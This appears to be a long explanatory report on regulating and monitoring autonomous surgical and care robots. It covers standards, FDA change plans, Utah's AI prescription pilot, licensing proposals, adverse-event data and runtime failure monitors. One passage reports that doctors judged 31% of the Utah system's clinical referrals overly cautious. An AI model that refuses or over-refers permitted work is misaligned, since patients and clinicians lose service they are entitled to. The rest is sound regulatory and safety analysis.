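IEC 80601-2-77, the standard for surgical robots, requires manufacturers to assess the risks of each degree of freedom, meaning each independent way the robot can move. They must limit force and speed, prevent unintended movement, and provide both an emergency stop and a controlled stop. They must also keep the coordinates of the controls matched to those of the instruments. Otherwise, a surgeon who moves a hand left could send the blade in another direction.

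All of this would help make the imaginary cutter safer, but it concerns how the robot moves far more than whether it should make the movement. If the camera system mistook the artery for fat, the arm could still cut it smoothly, within the permitted speed and force.

IEC TR 60601-4-1, the technical report mentioned earlier that grades each of a system's functions separately, deals with autonomy directly. For the cutter, a manufacturer could record that the surgeon selects the line, the robot carries out the cut, and both monitor it. This breakdown is more informative than calling the cutter a level 2 robot. Filling in the entry for monitoring should then lead the manufacturer to ask what the surgeon can see while smoke covers the lens. But a technical report contains guidance, not requirements, so a robot cannot pass or fail it, and the report sets no rate of success or harm.

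ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including those that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry a person. It addresses hazards from physical contact, navigation and the robot's own decisions. The standard excludes medical applications, although the Johner Institute suggests using it as a reference for care robots that are close to being medical devices. One manufacturer could describe a robot that steadies someone on the way to the bathroom as a care robot, while another could describe much the same machine as a rehabilitation device and have different legal duties.

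Designers also borrow from an industrial standard, ISO/TS 15066, which limits the force and pressure of contact between a worker and a robot. The Johner Institute warns that these limits need adapting for medicine, where a robot may touch exposed tissue instead of skin. The same caution should apply in a care home, because a push that a factory worker would barely notice could knock over a frail resident.

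### Updating a robot after approval

A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to submit a new application to the FDA. This is a particular burden for makers of robots with learned policies, who expect to retrain the robots as they collect more recordings. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA agree to certain changes in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan with the original application, and can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

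Guzman and colleagues list the three parts of a plan: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. In an invented example, the cutter's manufacturer wants permission to retrain the neural network that locates the artery. Under the description, the company could add new recordings from the same camera, but could not change the task, the type of patient or the 2-millimetre limit.

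The protocol would set the tests and the pass marks. The new network might have to locate the artery wall to within 0.8 millimetres in 99% of images from hospitals that contributed no training data. The robot might then have to complete 59 operations on phantoms without touching the artery, which is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%. The impact assessment would consider which patients the change might harm. Training on more recordings of patients with a lot of abdominal fat could improve the network for them but make it slightly worse for thin patients, so the company would test the two groups separately and keep the old version ready to restore.

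If the company later wanted to use the cutter on inflamed gallbladders, the plan would not cover that use because it would extend the robot's operating conditions. The FDA would need to review new evidence.

Even with a plan, a company has to start testing again with each new version. The plan sets beforehand how much testing is enough, so the company cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results. The protocol also has to limit repeated attempts. If an inadequate network has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such networks independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The company should have to count its attempts or test each candidate on fresh recordings. It should also compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed, because comparing it only with the previous version would allow the same gradual decline as a chain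 of 510(k) clearances.

The FDA has issued final guidance on change control plans for devices with AI. RAPS (2025) reported that the trade group AdvaMed and the device manufacturer Abbott supported making further guidance on these plans a priority. Similarly, under the European AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer specified it at the original assessment.

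Such plans cover changes the manufacturer intends, but a robot's performance can also drift while its software stays the same, for instance because a hospital starts treating older patients or buys brighter lights. Guzman and colleagues criticize regulators for giving too little guidance on detecting and responding to this drift. Suppliers can also cause unplanned changes. If a manufacturer buys its image-recognition model from another company, an update to that model can alter the behaviour of the whole robot, so the manufacturer needs a contract that prevents the supplier from changing the model without notice.

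The kidney robot would be hard to cover even with a well-written plan, because each patient gets new networks and nobody could run 59 operations on phantoms before every real one. The FDA would have to approve the process that produces the networks rather than each set of networks.

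## Should a robot earn autonomy in stages, as a clinician does?

The FDA normally authorizes a device once, for a stated use, while a surgeon becomes independent gradually. In the United States, a trainee passes exams, operates for years under supervision and gets a licence from a state medical board. Each hospital then decides which procedures the surgeon may perform there, and it can withdraw these permissions, called privileges. Several researchers have proposed similar steps for machines that make medical decisions.

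### When a machine practises medicine

Yang and colleagues, who devised the six-level autonomy scale, argue that a level 5 robot, and possibly a level 4 one, is practising medicine as well as being a medical device. In the United States the FDA regulates devices but leaves medical practice to the profession. This division works when a surgeon makes the decisions, because the profession checks the surgeon, but nobody licenses a robot that decides what to cut.

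They suggest that the FDA could certify that a robot's design is safe, and the medical establishment could license the "robotic surgeon" as it licenses human surgeons. For the imaginary tissue cutter, the FDA would examine whether the arm, camera and software work properly. A surgical board would decide which patients the robot may operate on and how closely someone must supervise it.

A surgical board would probably be better than the FDA at judging surgical decisions, but those decisions are hard to separate from the device's design. The cutter's 2-millimetre limit, for example, is both. The FDA has also already ruled on matters close to medical practice. The Aletta decides whether to put a needle in someone's arm, and the conditions for Sedasys specified both the patients and the staff. A second licence would be most useful if the body that issued it kept monitoring the robot and changed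 the robot's permissions as evidence came in.

The argument barely applies to the surgical robots now on sale. Yang and colleagues themselves say that at levels 1 to 4 the treating doctor still has significant control.

### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

The question has already caused a dispute in Utah, over software rather than a robot. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's AI system could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company followed a contract with safety and privacy protections. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the FDA declined to comment because it considered the matter outside its purview.

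The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It called for the programme's suspension, and several members said the programme was essentially practising medicine without a license, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. In effect, an office in the state's Department of Commerce had licensed the system by contract, without involving the device regulator or the medical board.

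The contract has three phases, in which doctors first review each decision before it reaches a pharmacy, then review decisions afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Healthesystems reports that the first phase ends after 250 patients in total, but Becker's Hospital Review reports 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Both describe a number of cases, not a required level of accuracy. Even 250 correct renewals in a row would only rule out an error rate above about 1.2%.

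Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it referred a case to a doctor on clinical grounds, the reviewers thought the referral was overly cautious 31% of the time. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has started an independent review.

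Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals, but these reviews would then be weaker evidence about the system. The programme was still in its first phase after seven months, so the system had not advanced simply because time had passed.

### What a licence might involve

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a licensing scheme for generative AI, which Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has published. An AI system would take the equivalent of national board exams and then do a supervised "residency" in an accredited health system. Its licence would specify its functions, its patients and its degree of autonomy. Each hospital would grant local privileges within that licence and could revoke them if the AI missed its quality targets.

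Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel make a similar proposal in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Bergman told Penn LDI that the system would have to match the median score of recent human candidates on the US medical licensing exams. The licence would last one or two years. He wants Congress to create a federal office to run the scheme, to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

Such a body could also be weak by design. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would create a board for autonomous clinical AI but require a two-thirds majority for any rule that restricts what the AI may do. That requirement could make it hard for the board to respond to a run of injuries.

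### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA raised a related idea for devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. The idea appears in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asked for public comments by 19 October. The paper is not specific to robots, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, warns that formal guidance could still be several steps away.

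The FDA's discussion paper grades risk on two axes, how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A device might offer information, direct someone to do something, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two of the FDA's examples, both of software acting alone. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

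These axes suit robots well. A robot that moves a camera by itself is fairly independent but can do little damage, while the cutter would rank high on both. For physical action, the second axis should also reflect how fast the harm happens. A doctor may be able to cancel a wrong prescription before the patient takes a pill, but a wrong cut injures the patient immediately.

Testing before marketing would have two stages. In the first, benchmarking, the finished device goes through many tests that involve no patient care. The FDA lists ten things to test, in four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, performance across different patients and conditions, and the ability to carry out several steps alone. Some would apply directly to the cutter. A device fails if it is confident when it should be uncertain or if it refuses too often. It should also stop for a human check before doing anything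 irreversible.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use any of five methods. In rising order of rigour, the manufacturer could:

- run the device on past patients' data;
- run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment;
- test it on actors playing patients;
- have clinicians judge its work on real cases;
- carry out a prospective study, which follows patients as they are treated.

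The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the two stages are essentially verification and validation under new names. She also objects that the paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should derive the requirements on which they would base their pass marks.

Clinical confirmation is harder to apply to physical action. In shadow deployment, a program that recommends drugs can run alongside a doctor for months with its output hidden, and a reviewer can judge each recommendation separately. A surgical robot can propose a first cut in the same way, but once the surgeon cuts somewhere else, the tissue is no longer as the robot's cut would have left it. Shadow deployment can therefore show whether the robot finds the artery, but not whether it can finish a dissection it has started badly.

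The FDA also suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A robot that passed by matching the median surgeon could still make patients worse off at a hospital with excellent surgeons.

The FDA's most contentious suggestion is that it might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. For example, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks regularly, and clinicians could review samples of the device's work. Innolitics, a consultancy that works for manufacturers, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before marketing tests one frozen version and can bankrupt a company. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.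 This reluctance seems sensible for a robot that cuts tissue, because the first patients would face unmeasured risks and might suffer irreversible injuries.

### Staged privileges for one task

A hospital group could apply these ideas to the cutter. All the thresholds here are invented.

| Stage | What the robot does | Grounds for promotion | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation only | Records where it locates the artery and where it would cut | 299 operations with no proposed cut inside the 2 mm limit | After a dangerous proposal, the manufacturer corrects the fault and the count restarts |
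| 2. Approval of each step | Displays each cut and makes it only if the surgeon approves | 299 operations in which the surgeon rejects no cut as dangerous | A dangerous proposal sends the robot back to stage 1 |
| 3. Supervised action | Cuts along the line while the surgeon watches, ready to stop it | 1,000 operations with no injury to the artery, and takeovers in fewer than 2% | One injury sends every robot back to stage 2 until investigators find the cause |
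| 4. Wider use | Does the same task in more hospitals, with less experienced supervisors | None; monitoring continues | Injuries or takeovers exceed an agreed rate, or someone installs an untested update |

By the statistics described earlier, 299 operations without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1%, and 1,000 rule out a rate above 0.3%. The first three stages need about 1,600 operations. That number is realistic for gallbladder removal, which is very common, but not for a rare operation.

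Cuts the supervisor rejects at stage 2 have to count as failures, because nobody checks each cut in advance at stage 3. So the kidney robot should stay at stage 2 if even a few of the plans its supervisor rejected were dangerous. At every stage, the hospitals should also count the patients the robot declined.

The cutter would start again at the observation stage for patients outside the tested operating conditions, such as those with inflamed gallbladders, but would keep its privileges for other patients.

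Withdrawal rules need the same care as promotion rules. If surgeons injure the artery in 1 of every 1,000 operations, a robot with the same injury rate would still have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one injury in its first 100 operations. One injury is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that the robot is worse than surgeons. Two or more injuries in those 100 operations would justify withdrawing the robot, because the chance of that happening at the surgeons' injury rate is only about 1 in 200.

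The same rule would raise false alarms once robots were widely used. If robots performed 10,000 operations a year and injured patients at the same rate as the surgeons, they would cause about ten injuries a year, and about once a year two of those would fall within 100 operations of each other by chance. At that stage, the hospitals should judge the robots on their overall injury rate.

### Where a robot differs from a trainee

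Exams predict how people will perform partly because examiners can assume that people share a large set of background abilities. No surgical exam checks whether the candidate would notice that the lights had gone out, because almost anyone would. A machine that answers the hard questions may lack some of these abilities, as did the network that lost track of the phases of rabbit surgery.

A high exam score is therefore weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, so the median exam score that Bergman and colleagues would require of a robot seems the least useful part of their proposal. The supervised period is more useful because it tests whatever the work demands, including abilities that nobody thought to put in an exam.

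Another difference is that a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients, while a software fault affects every copy. If 1,000 surgeons each have a 1% chance of picking up a dangerous habit this year, about ten of them will, and about 1% of patients will be exposed. If 1,000 robots share software that has a 1% chance of acquiring a dangerous fault, there is a 1% chance that all their patients will be exposed and a 99% chance that none will. The average number of patients exposed is the same, but hospitals would find the shared fault much harder to manage, because they couldn't replace a faulty robot with another copy. They might also have few surgeons left who were good at the operation, since Yang and colleagues expect that manual skills may decline as robots take over.

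An update can also change the robot's behaviour overnight. A licence lasting a year or two means little if the manufacturer replaces the controller after a month, so the licence would have to apply to a particular version. Change control plans cover updates the manufacturer has foreseen. Hospitals could reduce the remaining risk by installing each new version at a few sites first.

Licensing also influences doctors because they fear losing their livelihood. Suspending a robot's licence cannot deter the robot, but it can deter the manufacturer. Bressman and colleagues propose holding the supervising clinician and the institution liable for a system with a restricted licence, and shifting liability to developers as its autonomy increases.

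Manufacturers can test a robot far more often than anyone could test a surgeon. They can simulate a camera failure 1,000 times and repeat every earlier test on each new version. Innolitics has proposed running tests every night to catch unannounced changes by an outside AI supplier. A robot can also log every image, command and force, which gives a much more reliable record of an operation than a surgeon's memory. After an accident, investigators can run a corrected version of the software on the same images to see whether it would have made the same mistake.

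Evidence also accumulates quickly when many robots run the same software. If 500 such robots each did four operations a week, they would need less than two weeks to complete the 2,995 injury-free operations that rule out an injury rate above 0.1%.

These advantages are greater for recognising tissue than for cutting it. A nightly test can check whether the network still finds the artery in 10,000 stored images, but not how the blade behaves in a patient. The logs also contain only what the robot's sensors and software recorded. If the network labelled the artery as fat, the log will contain that error, and someone will have to look at the images to find it.

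Hospital privileges therefore seem a better model for robots than a general licence. They cover one procedure in one place, without assuming wider competence. Another reason for local checks, according to Bergman, is that a vendor's good results may not hold for a different hospital's patients. His example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

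### What monitoring after approval reveals

Staged privileges work only if someone notices when a robot does harm. In the United States, the law requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report incidents involving medical devices, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

In the largest study of these reports for surgical robots, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) wrote a program to search more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 about robotic surgery, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period, nearly all with robots they controlled themselves, so these older figures don't predict how autonomous robots will perform.

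The most common malfunctions were mundane. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, and instruments sparked in 10.5%. Unintended operation of an instrument, perhaps the malfunction closest to the worry about autonomy, accounted for 8.6%. In 10.4% of the reports, the team had to interrupt the procedure to restart the robot, switch to another technique or reschedule.

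Reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. Reports of all kinds rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 between 2004 and 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013. The robots may have become less reliable, or people may have become more willing to report minor malfunctions, but it is impossible to tell which from the database. The combined rate of injuries, deaths and switches to another technique was more than twice as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. This supports granting privileges separately for each kind of operation, although the researchers had to estimate how many of the less common operations took place.

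Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, and only 2% were voluntary. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, and their own figures support this. The reports include 780 operations in which the team switched to another technique, about 0.04% of all robotic operations. At hospitals that published their own records, teams switched because of a robot failure in 0.9% of operations on average, about 20 times as often. Those hospitals may not be typical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most such events never reached the database.

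The reports were also hard to interpret. The researchers found 160 reports that described an injury but were classified as a malfunction or "other", and they could not identify the type of surgery in 46% of cases. They warn that the database cannot be used to compare robotic with conventional surgery.

*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a more recent review, still calls this the most comprehensive data available. It adds an analysis of gynaecological reports from 2010 to 2020, in which most instrument malfunctions involved accessories rather than the robot itself.

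This kind of reporting would miss much of what hospitals need to know about an autonomous robot. If a supervisor rejects a dangerous cut and the patient is unharmed, probably nobody files a report. If a robot leaves part of a tumour behind, the cancer may come back years later, when nobody connects it with the robot. MAUDE also doesn't record how many operations took place, so Alemzadeh and colleagues had to take that number from the manufacturer's reports.

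The robots' own logs could fill most of these gaps if they recorded every operation, refusal, rejected plan and takeover, along with the software version. But the manufacturer would normally hold the logs, and it has an interest in how they are interpreted. So before the FDA accepts less advance evidence from the maker of a cutting robot, it should require the maker to give independent reviewers the complete logs, including those from operations that went well.

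## How can a robot tell that it is beyond its competence?

A robot needs to detect a problem during an operation, in time to protect the patient, because reviewers can study its logs only afterwards. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the robot while it works and can limit or stop it. Most monitors calculate a score that rises as the robot's behaviour or surroundings look less normal, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. According to *Progress Probes* (2026), a good monitor rarely raises an alarm in runs that succeed and raises one early in runs that fail.

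### Four things to monitor

| What the robot monitors | In surgery | On a hospital floor |
|---|---|---|
| Its hardware | A cable in the arm goes slack, so the instrument's tip is not where the motor's sensor puts it | A delivery robot's wheels slip on a wet floor, so it has travelled less far than its wheel counter shows |
| Its perception | Smoke from the blade covers the lens | The laser scanner does not register a glass door |
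| Its progress on the task | The needle has fallen out of the gripper, but the robot carries on with the stitch | The robot has opened its drawer at the ward, but nobody has taken the medicine |
| Whether the situation resembles those it was tested on | The gallbladder is inflamed, and every test used healthy ones | Builders have closed half of a corridor that was always clear during testing |

Hardware is usually the easiest to monitor, because engineers know what the readings should be. A monitor can check that two sensors on one joint agree, or that the camera's latest image is less than 50 milliseconds old. It can also check the assumptions behind a proof. For the skull-base robot, a simple timer could confirm that the control loop's delay stays within the limit. Zheng and colleagues suggest that future systems should monitor their own operating assumptions in this way.

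Progress is harder to monitor because most of a robot's sensors measure the state of the robot rather than the result of its actions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. Likewise, a fully closed clip applier does not prove that the duct is sealed, so the robot needs separate evidence, such as an image showing the clip across the whole duct.

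A robot can pass all of these checks and still be beyond its competence, as with the inflamed gallbladder in the table. Some limits depend on facts about the patient that a camera cannot show. For example, if the trials excluded patients who take a blood-thinning drug, the robot cannot detect the drug by looking at the tissue, so staff have to check for it before the robot starts.

### Disagreement among several models

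One way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to train several networks for the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, did this with a research version of the da Vinci that pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. They trained five networks on the same simulated examples, starting each from different random values. At every step, each network proposes a movement *p*ᵢ, and the robot makes the average movement *p̄*. The monitor calculates the variance, which is the average squared distance between the proposals and their average:

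variance = (1/5) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̄*|²

The networks all learned from the same examples, so they should agree in situations like those examples, but nothing in their training made them agree in other situations.

The amount of disagreement was a poor predictor of whether the robot would succeed. The change in disagreement after the first movement was a much better one, because disagreement fell further in attempts that succeeded. The team chose a threshold for this change using 30 trials and tested it in 40 more. The robot needed help in 21 of the 40, and the monitor requested it in 19 of those 21, a detection rate of about 90%. The monitor also requested help in 4 of the 19 trials in which the robot needed none, a false alarm rate of 21%.

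The success rate rose from 47.5% to 95% when a person finished the task after each alarm. Much of that improvement is due to the person. The monitor contributed by raising alarms at the right times, after a single movement and before most failures had developed.

The threshold did not transfer well to a new task. When the robot worked with one arm while a person controlled the other, the monitor triggered a request for help in 7 of 10 trials, although the robot needed help in only one. A second monitor, based on disagreement about rotation instead of position, triggered a request only in that trial. But on the original task, the rotation monitor had given twice as many false alarms as the position monitor, so a designer relying on those results would have chosen the wrong monitor for the new task.

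Disagreement between the networks can also be harmless. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two good ways around an obstacle. If some networks propose going left and others propose going right, the variance is high even though every proposal is sound. The average of the proposals, however, might go straight into the obstacle. The researchers tested a similar monitor in a suturing simulator. When the robot dropped its needle at step 8, the monitor did not detect this until step 30, possibly because the instrument or the artificial tissue mostly hid the needle. The alarms did not stop the robot in these tests, so it remains unclear whether a surgeon taking over at step 30 could still have prevented harm.

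### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also examine the camera image directly. A network reduces each training image to a list of numbers that describe its contents, and the monitor learns which combinations of these numbers are common. It then scores each new image by how improbable its combination is.

Checking for unfamiliar images works well when individual images look abnormal. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared several monitors on surgical practice tasks. One that looked for unfamiliar images detected all 40 failures in which the team had digitally added blood to the camera's view, but only 4 of the 20 in which the needle slipped in the gripper, because each image by itself looked ordinary.

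A robot does not always need to stop when it encounters an unfamiliar image. Empleo and colleagues moved the artificial tissue while the robot was approaching it, which had never happened in training, and the robot often adjusted successfully. If a monitor stopped the robot whenever it encountered something new, the robot would lose the main advantage of a learned policy, its ability to adapt.

### Comparing predicted with observed results

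Huang and colleagues designed their own monitor to catch failures like the slipping needle. They used recordings of successful demonstrations to train a world model, which is a network that predicts how the camera's view will change in response to the robot's commands. The monitor then works in three steps:

1. It gives the world model four recent images and the robot's next four commands.
2. It waits for the robot to carry out those commands.
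3. It scores how far the view that results lies from the range of views the world model treats as normal.

When the robot tries to lift a needle, the needle should rise with the gripper. If the needle stays on the tissue, the score goes up, even though a needle lying on tissue is an ordinary sight.

The team tested the monitors on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a research da Vinci with artificial tissue. There were 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones. These are the results with a camera mounted near the instrument's tip (the policies in the fourth row used a fixed camera as well):

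| Type of monitor | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted against observed view | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same, without knowing the commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Unfamiliar images | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| A general vision-language model shown the video | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| The world model's own uncertainty | 4.1% | 0% |

The winning monitor will probably perform worse in a hospital than it did in testing. It detected 98.7% of the 230 failures that the team caused deliberately, for example by opening the gripper, but 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally. With a fixed camera that viewed the whole workspace, its overall detection rate fell to 46.2%. Like that camera, an endoscope is not mounted on the instrument it films, so the detection rate in real surgery might be closer to 46.2%. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since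 2 false alarms in 80 runs are compatible with a true rate of almost 8%.

The alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began, so this monitor detects failures but does not forecast them. That delay may be acceptable for a dropped needle, but the imaginary tissue cutter, moving at 5 millimetres per second, would travel almost 5 millimetres in that time. Because the cutter must stay at least 2 millimetres from the artery, it would still need a separate layer to enforce that distance.

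Detecting a failure is also easier than identifying its type. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a monitor for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On a real robot doing familiar tasks, one version identified the type of failure correctly 54% of the time. On new tasks it was correct 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The type matters because a dropped needle and a blocked camera require different responses. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore recommends judging a monitor together with the action its alarm triggers.

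Other researchers detect errors made by surgeons who control the robot themselves. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2026) combined video, instrument movements and written descriptions of the surgical activity. Its accuracy score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, improved on earlier methods by up to 5% on one set of recordings and 16.6% on another. An autonomous robot could use the same three kinds of information.

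### Learning where the robot has needed help

The monitors described so far look for trouble during a task. A competence-aware system instead uses the robot's history to decide, before each action, how much autonomy is justified. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) defines such a system as a combination of three models. For a delivery robot, they might contain the following:

- The domain model describes the corridors, doors and lifts, and the time each route takes.
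- The autonomy model lists how independently the robot may do each thing in each place. At a certain door it might go through alone, go through while someone watches, or ask someone to open it.
- The human feedback model predicts whether a person will approve, object or take over.

The planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost that uses only the levels of autonomy the robot is allowed in each situation. The feedback model changes each time a person responds. The robot may go through automatic doors alone after people have approved this many times, but it will ask for help at a heavy fire door or choose another route after people have taken over there several times.

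*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) proves that, under the usual assumptions about learning, a competence-aware system eventually settles on the best level of autonomy for each situation, regardless of its initial predictions of human feedback. The robot tries a new level only when a person is there to respond. This resembles the staged privileges that hospitals could give a surgical robot, except that software raises the robot's level of autonomy, separately for each situation.

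The method gives the earliest warning, because the robot can ask for help before it starts. But it needs repeated experience, which is much safer to gain opening fire doors than working beside an artery. It also depends on which distinctions the designers included in the domain model. If the model does not record which way a door opens, people's responses will look inconsistent, and the robot may ask for help at every door. And a supervisor who approves everything without looking would teach the robot that it is competent everywhere.

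### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

When a monitor produces a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this threshold from a modest number of test cases and limits the rate of false alarms, whatever the distribution of the scores. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) used it to predict an instrument's next movement, and they believe they were the first to apply it to surgical guidance.

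Suppose the cutter's manufacturer wants no more than 5% of successful operations to set off an alarm. It would:

1. collect *n* successful operations for calibration and record the highest score the monitor reached in each;
2. set *α*, the acceptable probability of a false alarm, to 0.05;
3. sort the *n* scores and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up;
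4. raise an alarm in a new operation whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

With *n* = 99, the formula gives 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The guarantee is that, for a new successful operation,

P(highest score > threshold) ≤ *α*

If nothing distinguishes the new operation from the 99 calibration operations, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 operations is equally likely.

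For *α* = 0.05, the calibration set needs at least 19 cases. With only 18, the formula would set the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which would not exist. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs for each task, so their threshold was the highest of the 19 scores.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the manufacturer might have collected, so the true false alarm rate with a particular set can be higher. There is a 1 in 20 chance that it is above 9% with a set of 99 operations, or above 14.6% with a set of 19. A cautious manufacturer would therefore use a larger set or a stricter *α*.

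A more serious limitation is that this guarantee covers only false alarms. Conformal prediction can make an informative score easier to use, but it doesn't improve the score itself. If the monitor gave every operation a random score, the guarantee would still hold, but the monitor would detect only about 5% of failures.

People may also misread what an alarm means. *SAFE* (2025), which predicts failures from the internal activity of the robot's control network, describes its alarms as having a "nominal confidence" of 1 − *α*. With *α* = 0.05, that is 95%, but the share of alarms that are real can be much lower. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of operations, and its monitor detects 95% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful operations. In 1,000 operations there would be 19 real alarms and 49 false ones, so 28% of the alarms would be real.

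### New patients and linked decisions

Exchangeability is a strong assumption in medicine. If all 99 calibration patients had healthy gallbladders, a patient with an inflamed one is not exchangeable with them. Scarred tissue might raise the scores even when the operation is going well, and the false alarm rate could then be 30% or more. Other changes could lower the scores. For example, a dim picture might hide details that the monitor relies on, causing it to miss failures it used to detect.

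Including some inflamed gallbladders in the calibration set helps, but the 5% limit on false alarms still applies to the average across patients. If one patient in ten has an inflamed gallbladder, a false alarm rate of 20% for them and 3.3% for everyone else satisfies the guarantee. To keep the rate within 5% for each group, the manufacturer would have to calibrate them separately, which requires data from more operations.

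Researchers face the same problem with new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that the guarantee depends on exchangeability, but describes calibrating on familiar tasks as standard practice because runs of the new ones are not yet available. *FailureSpot* (2026) also sets its threshold using familiar tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detection more reliable when images or instructions differ from those used in calibration. This could help with changes designers can foresee, such as brighter lights, but is less likely to help with anatomy that nobody thought to include.

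Linked decisions cause another problem. Suppose the manufacturer calibrated the monitor to a 5% false alarm rate on single cuts, and an operation involves ten. If the cuts were independent, about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of successful operations would have at least one false alarm. But each cut changes the tissue that the robot sees next, so a slightly wrong first cut can leave the robot in a position that never occurred in the calibration cases. The 5% rate is then no longer guaranteed for the cuts that follow.

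The usual solution is to treat a whole procedure as one case and record only its highest score, as in the steps above. The guarantee then covers the whole procedure, however many decisions it contains. But 99 calibration cases then require 99 operations, whereas ten might be enough if each cut counted as a case. A single threshold also has to suit every phase, including those in which the score is naturally high. SAFE addresses this with a threshold that varies over time. When Huang and colleagues tried a varying threshold, their false alarms disappeared, but detection fell from 95.6% to 87.5%.

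### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a question. Much of this work began with KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a large language model, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

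The language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. These probabilities are often overconfident, so the team calibrates them. For each calibration case, the score is 1 minus the model's probability for the correct option, and conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold *q*. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if there are more, it asks a person to choose.

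Suppose *q* is 0.8 (an invented value), so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks.

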